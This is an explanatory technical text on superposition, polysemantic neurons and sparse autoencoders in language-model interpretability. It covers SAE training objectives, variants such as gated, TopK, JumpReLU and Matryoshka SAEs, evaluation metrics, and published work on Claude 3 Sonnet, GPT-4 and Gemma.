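The compressed layer $h$ has no nonlinear function and therefore no special axes, so these results don't yet involve neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another model to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 ReLU neurons. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, computing each absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. When each feature was active 30% of the time, every neuron responded to a single feature, but when each was active 0.1% of the time, every neuron responded to many. At frequencies in between,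 many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for a few others. Such a neuron looks monosemantic if we examine only the inputs that activate it most strongly. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models.

### Why high dimensions have so much room

A $d$-dimensional space can hold only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Chan points out that random corners of a hypercube are usually nearly perpendicular. If coin tosses set each coordinate of two vectors to either $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, their dot product is the average of $d$ random signs. These signs mostly cancel, so the dot product's typical size is only $1/\sqrt d$.

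With 10,000 dimensions, that is 0.01. By a standard bound, the probability that the dot product of two random corners is above 0.1 or below −0.1 is less than $2e^{-50}$. We could therefore pick about $e^{25}$ corners, or 70 billion, before expecting one pair with an angle outside 84 to 96 degrees.

A network can't necessarily use all these directions, because the small errors add up. If 100 features are active at once, their combined interference with any other feature is typically about $\sqrt{100/10{,}000} = 0.1$, and with 2,500 active features it is 0.5. Elhage and colleagues applied results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to their toy model. They found that at a fixed level of sparsity, the limit on recoverable features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. There can still be many features per dimension if the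 features are very rare, as many features of text, such as a mention of one moderately well-known person, probably are.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The toy models show that superposition can occur, but how much occurs in real networks is much less certain. Elhage and colleagues argue that their results match earlier observations. In InceptionV1, for example, later layers detect more specific, and presumably rarer, things and contain more polysemantic neurons. However, they already knew about these observations when they built the models, and polysemantic neurons have other possible causes.

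Rotation is the simplest reason a neuron can respond to more than one property. If a layer represents colour and shape along two directions turned 45 degrees from the axes of its two neurons, both neurons respond to both properties, even though the layer has only as many features as dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the features' directions overlap and a decoder can still recover them, rather than by how neurons respond.

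Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally likely features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each is always followed by its own token. The model predicts that token, and its loss is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the correct token.

- If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and spreads its guess over the other three tokens the rest of the time. The loss is $\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
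- If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always has two candidates left. The loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Nothing later in the model can recover whether A or B was present, so the neuron isn't an example of superposition.

Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when a network has more neurons than features. For instance, if 1,000 features each start out most strongly connected to a random one of 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs of features will share a neuron. Training can then strengthen the overlap instead of removing it.

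Chan adds several other routes:

- **Imperfect training.** Training may settle on a messy solution that is nearly as good as the best one. Sparse features make this more likely, because two features that share a neuron rarely cause an error.
- **Correlated features.** One neuron may represent a mixture of two properties that usually occur together. Datasets contain many correlations that people overlook, such as traces of a particular camera.
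- **Unfamiliar intermediate steps.** If a network multiplies $x$ and $y$ by way of $x + y$ and $x - y$, as in one account of the modular addition network, a researcher who varies one input at a time will see neurons that respond to both.
- **Non-linear representations.** In one experiment on InceptionV1, multiplying a layer's activations by a constant changed the predicted label from a cougar to a fire screen. If the features were simply directions, this should have given more of the same features.
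- **Memorisation without features.** In theory, a network could encode its inputs as dense binary codes and look up the answers. Chan considers the known constructions too contrived for training to find.

Correlations and unfamiliar steps don't plausibly explain the clearest cases, such as a neuron that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean, though some researchers argued in 2026 that many seemingly unrelated responses have a common origin. Chan has no clear example of a real model with polysemantic neurons but no superposition, and thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of polysemantic neurons. That seems a fair reading of the evidence from before 2026, which gave researchers good reason to doubt that neurons were the right units, but much less reason to be sure of what should replace them.

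### Three strategies

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed three strategies for listing every feature in a model. Researchers could build models without superposition, find the directions of features in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two by training models whose features are easier to find.

The first option is appealing because each neuron would represent one feature, so researchers could examine the neurons one by one. In the toy models, superposition disappeared when Elhage and colleagues penalized the size of the activations, but the model's errors increased. They expected removing superposition to make real models perform much worse too. They hoped that mixture-of-experts designs, which run only some blocks of neurons for each token, might reduce this loss by adding neurons with little extra computation.

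Finding the directions after training doesn't affect the model's performance, but the calculation is enormous and nobody knows how many directions to look for. For a large language model, Elhage and colleagues imagined that researchers would have to break down a table of activations, covering millions of neurons and billions of tokens, into perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons.

By October 2023, Anthropic had given up on building models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues report trying several ways of making activations sparse during training, including allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. That limit removed superposition, but many neurons were still polysemantic. They attribute this to the logarithmic loss used to train language models, which is lower when a neuron narrows down the next token in several unrelated situations than when it identifies one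 of those situations perfectly.

The argument applies only when features outnumber neurons. With four neurons, the model in the example could give each feature its own neuron and reduce the loss to zero. So the argument doesn't rule out every way of training a more readable model, and researchers have since tried making the weights sparse instead of the activations.

The polysemantic neuron's advantage also depends on the choice of loss. If we score the same example by squared error, a uniform guess among $k$ tokens has a loss of $1 - 1/k$. The neuron that fires only for A then gives an average loss of $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac12$, and the one that fires for A and B also gives $\tfrac12$, so neither is better. Bricken and colleagues could not change the loss that makes a language model good at predicting text. Instead, they used squared error to train a sparse autoencoder on the finished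 model's activations.

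## How does a sparse autoencoder break activations into parts?

A sparse autoencoder expands an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then approximately rebuilds the activation from that list. This is the reverse of the toy models of superposition, which compressed a list of features into a shorter vector. Nobody labels the data or specifies which features to look for.

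### From an activation to a list of latents

Researchers first choose one place in the model, such as an MLP layer or the residual stream at a certain depth. They run the model on a large amount of text and save the activation vector there for many tokens. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages, then shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors so that each training batch would contain vectors from a wide variety of text. For larger models, the saved vectors take up a lot of storage. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report that 8 billion activation vectors from one place in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, fill more than 100 terabytes.

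The language model itself stays fixed from here on. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns an activation $x$ into a list of strengths:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

Each entry $f_i$ belongs to one latent. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction along which that latent reads the activation, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds an offset for each latent. If the weighted sum plus the offset is negative, the ReLU sets the latent to zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up one fixed direction $d_i$ for each active latent:

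$$x' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

The directions $d_i$ make up the dictionary. The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the number of dimensions in the activation. Bricken and colleagues tried factors from 1 to 256 on their layer of 512 neurons and mostly studied a dictionary with a factor of 8, or 4,096 latents.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise, on average over the saved activations,

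$$\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the squared error. The second, usually called the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the latents, and researchers choose $\lambda$ to set how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. They would rather penalize the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

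Halving every $f_i$ and doubling the length of every $d_i$ would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the $f_i$ any sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each $d_i$ at 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each $f_i$ in the penalty by the length of its $d_i$.

A latent can read along one direction (its encoder direction) and write along another (its decoder direction). Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different parts of base64 text (a way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols). Their decoder directions were similar, but their encoder directions were further apart, which helped the SAE distinguish the three cases. In a replication on another small model, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions,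 an angle of 60 degrees.

### More unknowns than equations

Knowing the activation and the dictionary is not enough to determine the strengths. An activation with 512 numbers gives 512 equations for 4,096 unknown strengths, so infinitely many lists of strengths would produce the same activation.

Compressed sensing gets around this by requiring the answer to be sparse. If two different lists, each with at most $k$ active latents, gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. In 512 dimensions, any 512 directions without special alignments are linearly independent, so no such combination exists if $2k \le 512$. There is therefore at most one answer with 256 or fewer active latents. The practical limit is lower, because real activations are noisy and some combinations of directions nearly cancel.

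The list with the fewest active latents is hard to find. There are about $4 \times 10^{29}$ ways to choose 10 latents out of 4,096, and the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. A common shortcut is to look for the non-negative list with the smallest total strength instead. This works in the earlier example of three directions in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. The three directions add up to zero, so if the true strengths are (1, 0.4, 0), every list of the form $(1+t,\ 0.4+t,\ t)$ gives the same activation. The third strength is $t$, which can't be negative, so the total is smallest at $t = 0$, which gives the true list.

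This argument assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. If they are, we could recover those sums, but the argument is not evidence that a language model's activations have this form.

### Why Anthropic chose a weak method

Statisticians and engineers developed methods for learning dictionaries long before language models existed. Many of these methods search, over a series of steps, for the best strengths for each activation separately. An SAE's encoder computes just one weighted sum and one ReLU per latent, so it can only approximate that search. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods but preferred the SAE.

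Researchers chose SAEs over stronger methods partly because an SAE can train on billions of activations. They also worried that the stronger methods might recover features that the model itself can't access. Like an SAE, a model's own MLP layers apply weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function to activations, so an SAE should be about as good as they are at separating features.

In the triangle example, the search recovered (1, 0.4, 0) exactly, but the toy model's one-step ReLU readout returned (0.8, 0, 0) and lost the second feature. If a model's next layer reads its input in the same way, the second feature is in the activation but has no effect through that readout, so an explanation that included it would be misleading.

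This is a sensible reason to distrust very powerful methods, but it does not show that an SAE detects the same things the model uses. Training can set the encoder's weights freely, so a latent may pick up a direction that no later layer uses. An SAE may also miss something that several later layers could extract together, because its encoder has only a single step. Researchers still use the older algorithms too. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds an SAE around matching pursuit, a 1993 method that repeatedly picks the best-fitting direction and subtracts its contribution.

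### Measuring the result

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents with a strength above zero on each token. Templeton and colleagues report an L0 below 300 for dictionaries of up to 34 million latents.

Variance explained measures how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and the sums run over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always returned the average would score 0%. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65%.

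Loss recovered measures how much the remaining error harms the model. Researchers put $x'$ in place of $x$, run the rest of the model, and see how much worse its predictions get. If $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with the reconstruction, and $L_0$ its loss when they set the activation to zero, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}.$$

Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%.

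A high percentage of loss recovered can be misleading, because the score compares the SAE with setting the residual stream to zero, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Lieberum and colleagues therefore report the increase in loss directly. They also found that SAEs on the residual stream increased the loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, although all three explained roughly similar shares of the variance. They think this is probably because every later layer depends on the residual stream, while a single layer adds only a small part of it.

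Many latents are also useless. If a latent's weighted sum is negative for every activation, its strength is always zero and the ReLU passes back no gradient to change that. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens, though this could include latents for very rare features. By this measure, about 2% of the latents were dead in Templeton and colleagues' dictionary of 1 million, 35% in their dictionary of 4 million, and 65% in their dictionary of 34 million.

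Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents during training by pointing them at activations the SAE was rebuilding badly. Gao and colleagues started each latent with its reading direction matching its writing direction, and added a second training task that uses the dead latents to rebuild the error left by the active ones. In their tests, up to 90% of latents died without such measures, but only 7% died in the 16-million-latent SAE trained with them.

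### Shrinkage

The penalty on total strength also has a side effect. Suppose an activation contains a single feature with a true strength of 2, and one latent has exactly the right direction. The loss is

$$(2 - f)^2 + \lambda f.$$

Setting the derivative $-2(2 - f) + \lambda$ to zero gives $f = 2 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss is lowest at a strength of 1.8, where it is $0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76$. At the correct strength of 2, it is 0.8. The SAE therefore underestimates the feature's strength even though it could represent the feature perfectly. This doesn't improve sparsity, since one latent is active either way.

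Statisticians call this shrinkage. In this example, every strength falls by the same 0.2, so weak features lose the largest share. A feature with a strength of 1 loses a fifth of it, and any feature at or below 0.2 disappears, as Wright and Sharkey (2024) point out in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*.

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tested whether correcting the strengths after training would fix the shrinkage. They froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but improved reconstruction much less than their new design did. The penalty had apparently led the SAE to learn worse directions as well as smaller strengths.

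### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs

An encoder determines whether a latent is active and, if so, how strongly. With an ordinary ReLU, both depend on the same number, the latent's weighted sum plus an offset. Suppose the weighted sum is 2 when the latent's feature is present, but interference from other features can raise it to 0.5 when the feature is absent. An offset of −0.5 keeps the latent inactive when the feature is absent, but it also reduces the activation from 2 to 1.5 when the feature is present.

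Gated SAEs use two sums, $g_i$ to decide whether the latent is active and $m_i$ to set its strength:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(m_i) & \text{if } g_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Both sums use the same direction, with different scales and offsets. The penalty applies only to the positive part of $g_i$, so it no longer pushes down the strength. An on/off switch gives no gradient, so an extra loss term trains the $g_i$ so that their positive parts also reconstruct the activation. In typical settings, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary ones to reconstruct activations about as accurately.

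TopK SAEs drop the penalty. The encoder computes every latent's weighted sum, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises only the squared error. Gao and colleagues could therefore choose L0 directly instead of searching for a value of $\lambda$ that produced it. The drawback is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, however simple or complicated it is. A later version, BatchTopK, keeps the largest $k \times B$ values across a batch of $B$ tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

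JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. If $z_i$ is the latent's weighted sum, including its offset,

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the interference in the example is filtered out and the latent still has the value 2. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train these SAEs on the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, which is the penalty researchers originally wanted. For a single feature of strength $s$, leaving the latent on adds $\lambda$ to the loss, and turning it off adds $s^2$. This penalty removes shrinkage, but the SAE can still lose weak features. With $\lambda = 0.4$, it keeps a feature of strength 2 at its full value and drops any feature weaker than $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63.

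The thresholds are hard to train because moving one slightly usually changes nothing for a given activation. But the average loss over many activations changes smoothly, since a few sums always lie close to the threshold. The training method estimates the gradient from those few. On Gemma 2 9B, at the same sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs rebuilt activations better than gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs.

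### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs address the tendency of large dictionaries to learn specialised latents over general ones. This tendency arises because training encourages the SAE to use few latents at once. A latent for "comma" can include everything that commas share with other punctuation marks, which makes a separate latent for "punctuation mark" redundant.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points $m$. The SAE has to rebuild the activation from the first $m$ latents alone at every cut-off, and training adds up the errors:

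$$\sum_{m} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} f_i\, d_i\Big) \Big\rVert^2.$$

If the cut-offs are 1,000 and 10,000, for instance, the first 1,000 latents have to reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the other 9,000. General latents are best for this, and the later ones can then specialise. Nesting makes reconstruction from the full dictionary slightly less accurate. It also doesn't guarantee that the same latents return in another training run or at another level of sparsity, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

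Nesting changes the loss rather than the rule for activating latents, so researchers can combine it with the other designs. Bussmann and colleagues used it with BatchTopK. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used a version of the nested loss in *Gemma Scope 2* to train JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models.

### What the training objective leaves out

All these versions are trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few active latents. Researchers hope that sparse latents will be understandable to people, but the losses don't measure this, so a low loss doesn't guarantee it. An SAE for the toy network could memorise individual pictures. Similarly, Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many latents could rebuild every activation perfectly with a single active latent and explain nothing.

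There is also no set of correct answers to check an SAE against, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to show whether an SAE was working, including one based on the total information in the SAE and its latents, but found none satisfactory. Instead, they read through latents by hand, checked how often each was active, and tested the method on toy data with known features.

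The standard objective also doesn't account for how the model uses an activation. Squared error depends only on the size of a mistake, so two equally large errors get the same penalty even if one is along a direction that determines the next word and the other is along a direction that no later layer uses. Gao and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal by Braun and colleagues to instead train SAEs to minimize how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions.

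Bricken and colleagues see an advantage in this omission. Their SAE had no information about how its directions affect the model's output, so those effects can serve as an independent test. If removing a latent that is active on Arabic text makes the model worse at predicting Arabic, the training objective alone can't have produced the match between the latent's activity and its effect.

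## How did sparse autoencoder features become the standard unit?

The idea behind SAEs comes from neuroscience. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals each respond to an edge or bar at a particular place, angle and scale. To explain why, Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained an algorithm to rebuild patches of natural photographs by adding up a few patterns from a learned set. The learned patterns closely resembled those that simple cells respond to. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they considered sets with more patterns than the images have dimensions, a property shared by SAEs with an expansion factor above 1.

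Olshausen and Field treated neurons as the sparse parts that make up an image. As Templeton and colleagues point out, interpretability researchers instead treat the activity of neurons as the data and hope to find the sparse parts that make it up.

Researchers tried sparse dictionary methods on word vectors before they tried them on transformers. A word such as "bank" has a single vector, although it can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. In 2018, Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to study how the vectors of ambiguous words combine several senses. Templeton and colleagues trace the modern notion of superposition partly to this work. Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on word vectors. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. However, their dictionary had fewer directions than the stream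 has dimensions, so it could not have separated the features that superposition predicts, which outnumber the dimensions.

The toy models of superposition gave researchers a reason to try larger dictionaries. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had worked together at the AI company Conjecture, published an interim report called *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from known features and tested whether they could recover those features. An autoencoder with one hidden layer and an L1 penalty was enough, although they had expected to need something more complicated. The method worked poorly on real language models at first, but a follow-up on a tiny model with a 16-dimensional residual stream looked more promising. Bricken and colleagues credit this team with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while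 Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several approaches.

### Two papers in autumn 2023

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023) was the first paper to test SAEs systematically on ordinary language models. It mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Training an SAE typically took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

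Cunningham and colleagues compared latents with other directions using a scoring method from OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote a short description of a latent based on passages where the latent was active. GPT-3.5 then used only that description to predict how active the latent would be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. They scored the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods in the same way. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are as independent as possible.

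SAE latents scored clearly higher than all of these in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. ICA is the most informative comparison. The residual stream's coordinates are a weak baseline because the stream has no natural axes, and Cunningham and colleagues found the coordinates no more interpretable than random directions.

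The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57 and averaged 0.31. One latent, which GPT-4 described as responding to the letter "W" and words that begin with it, scored 0.55. The latent at −0.11 had the much vaguer description "actions performed by a subject or object". A low score may reflect a confusing latent or a poor description, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

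Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents affect the model's behaviour. They used sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the model should predict "Bob". They ran the model on a version with a different name in place of Bob, then copied the values of selected latents from that run into the original. They needed to copy fewer latents than PCA components to change the prediction by a given amount. This suggests that the latents separate the relevant information more finely, at least for this task.

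The reconstructions were far from perfect. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream after one layer of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. On MLP layers, so many latents were dead that the remaining ones sometimes numbered fewer than the neurons. Cunningham and colleagues also varied the sparsity penalty, hoping to find a point where accuracy suddenly stopped improving, which would have suggested a natural number of active latents. Accuracy changed smoothly instead, which they took as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition.

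Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* followed in October. Bricken and colleagues chose a much weaker model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, and studied it in much more detail. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors. Since the MLP layer is the last step before the output, a latent's effect on the score of each possible next token is almost linear, so the team could calculate it directly from the weights. They acknowledge that an almost linear path to the output also makes linear features more likely, so the results might not carry over to deeper models.

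Their main evidence was a blinded comparison of latents with neurons. Polysemantic neurons can look monosemantic on the inputs that activate them most strongly, so Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's range of activity into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored the intervals without knowing whether a unit was a latent or a neuron. The maximum score was 14, with points for:

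- confidence in an interpretation of the unit (up to 3);
- how well the examples fitted the interpretation (up to 5);
- how well it matched the tokens that the unit makes more likely (up to 3);
- how specific it was (up to 3).

Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented. Examples with weaker activity fitted the interpretations less well, which might mean that some latents point in slightly the wrong direction.

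The difference is very large, but it rests on one person's judgement. The team also excluded 168 dead latents and another 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million, together 11% of the main dictionary. A larger automated test showed a smaller gap. Anthropic's model Claude read a description of each unit and guessed which tokens the unit would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons (random guessing would score 50%).

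Bricken and colleagues then asked whether the latents were accidents of one training run. They trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start, trained an SAE on it, and looked there for the best match to each original latent. The median correlation between a latent's activity and that of its match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Some of this advantage may come from having more candidates, since each latent had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron only 512. Still, many of the matches were very close. The latents therefore seem to reflect something that training on this data tends to produce, although the two models also shared an architecture.

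Even so, the main dictionary missed about a fifth of what the MLP layer contributes to the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues took "an agnostic position" on whether features are fundamental units of the model or just a convenient description.

Neel Nanda, an outside commentator on the work, repeated the core experiment on another one-layer model and released two trained SAEs. Many of the latents were interpretable, and 92% of them were spread over too many neurons for ten to account for them. But more than half of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these responded to the same direction in the model's activations. That direction also appeared in SAEs trained from different random initializations, and Nanda could not work out what it meant.

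### Scaling up to Claude and GPT-4

A one-layer transformer can barely write a sentence, so the next question was whether the method would work on a model that people use. Bricken and colleagues thought much of the field's agenda might now depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", which large AI companies are good at solving. In their example, an SAE with an expansion factor of 100, trained on a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the language model.

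In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained their dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. It also sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so if several MLP layers each contribute part of a feature, the stream combines the parts. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, but only about 12 million in the largest were working, and the rest were dead.

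Many latents were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. The best-known one, for the Golden Gate Bridge, responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, even though the team had trained the SAE only on text. Other latents responded both to examples of a concept and to discussions of it. For instance, one was active on code with security flaws and on prose about such flaws. These results are hard to explain if latents only detect particular words.

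The latents also weren't just copies of neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary with every MLP neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. In an automated comparison of 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, the latents were again easier to explain.

The team used the three dictionaries to work out a rough rule for how large a dictionary has to be to contain a latent for a given concept. They checked each dictionary for latents for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each name appears in the training text. A dictionary had about an even chance of containing a latent for a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a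 billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion working latents. An SAE that has no latent for a concept can still identify it through a combination of broader latents. New York City, for example, could be "large city that isn't a capital" plus "in New York State".

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The team thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. With existing methods, finding them all in every layer would take more computing power than training the model had, which the team called untenable. They also did not know how the training loss should weigh accuracy against sparsity.

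Templeton and colleagues found latents that responded to text about deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. They warned against reading too much into this, because a model can represent deception without being deceptive, and the human writing it is trained on contains many stories about betrayal. They considered it more informative to ask when such latents become active.

OpenAI published its own results two weeks later. Gao and colleagues trained their SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4, taken five sixths of the way through the model. Their most useful addition was a formula for how the reconstruction error depends on the number of latents $n$ and the number active on each token. If we set the number active to 32, the fitted formula for GPT-4 becomes roughly

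$$L(n) \approx 0.20 + 1.49\, n^{-0.163},$$

where $L$ is the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained after training until it stops improving. With 1 million latents, $L$ is about 0.36, and with 16 million it is about 0.30. So 16 times as many latents remove only a sixth of the error. The formula also has a floor of 0.20 that no number of latents would get below. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that is much harder to model.

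"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" judged SAEs by more than reconstruction. It used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on properties such as the sentiment or language of a text, and measured how well the best single latent predicted each answer. Larger dictionaries generally did better, although the SAEs weren't trained on these tasks. But larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy, and the returns from adding latents diminished faster, so an SAE that is large enough for one generation of models may be too small for the next.

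### Why other researchers adopted them

SAEs do not need labelled data, which is probably their greatest attraction. To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a property first and then collect examples with and without it. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but one run produces millions of candidate features, and finding the relevant ones may take only a few prompts. Templeton and colleagues tried a simple alternative in a few cases, subtracting the activations for one or more negative examples from those for positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions by looking at the text that activated them most. They note that they used very few examples and that probes might do better with more data.

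An SAE can also find features that few researchers would think to label and train a probe for. Of the three base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found, one responded mainly to letters and one to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the team decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text.

Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about the Othello network, where researchers first probed for black and white discs although the network represented them as "mine" and "yours". Training an SAE would not have required that assumption, but it might not have revealed how the network represented the discs either. When Robert Aizi trained SAEs on an Othello network in 2024, they recovered only 9 of 180 features of the board. Training without labels therefore avoids some of the researchers' assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee that the SAE will learn the features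 they need.

Predictable scaling also made the method attractive to companies. In experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, the training loss fell roughly as a power law as computing power increased, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues could therefore use small experiments to plan a large one, as AI companies already do when training language models. But these scaling laws predict the loss, and researchers want explanations. Automated interpretability scores don't fully solve this problem, since *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for SAEs trained on networks with random weights and on trained networks.

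An SAE also needs only a large supply of vectors from a model, so researchers could apply the same method almost anywhere. By May 2024 they had trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and on image models. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied them to embeddings of astronomy and computer science abstracts, in which a single vector summarises each abstract. The error again followed a power law. With 32 active latents, doubling the dictionary size reduced the error by about 9% in both fields.

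Researchers have also trained SAEs on protein models such as ESM-2 and on the genome model Evo 2. Some latents match structures that biologists had already annotated, such as binding sites in proteins and the boundaries of exons, the parts of a gene that remain in its finished RNA. These matches offer a check that is often missing for text, because biologists made the annotations independently of the SAE.

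### Shared dictionaries and tools

Much of the later research depended on SAEs that others had released, because few university groups could afford to train them on a large model. Gao and colleagues published their code, a full set of SAEs for the small version of GPT-2, and a website for browsing the latents of GPT-2 and GPT-4. Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every layer of GPT-2's residual stream. SAELens, an open-source library, lets researchers train SAEs or load existing ones, and SAEBench compares them on a common set of tests. Neuronpedia, a website by Johnny Lin and Bloom, has a page for each latent with examples of text that activates it, so people can look at a model's latents without running any code.

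The largest open collections came from Google DeepMind, where Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope in 2024, with SAEs for every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Researchers could now follow a computation through a whole model using dictionaries made the same way. The release also helped make SAE latents the default unit, because using them had become much easier than developing an alternative.

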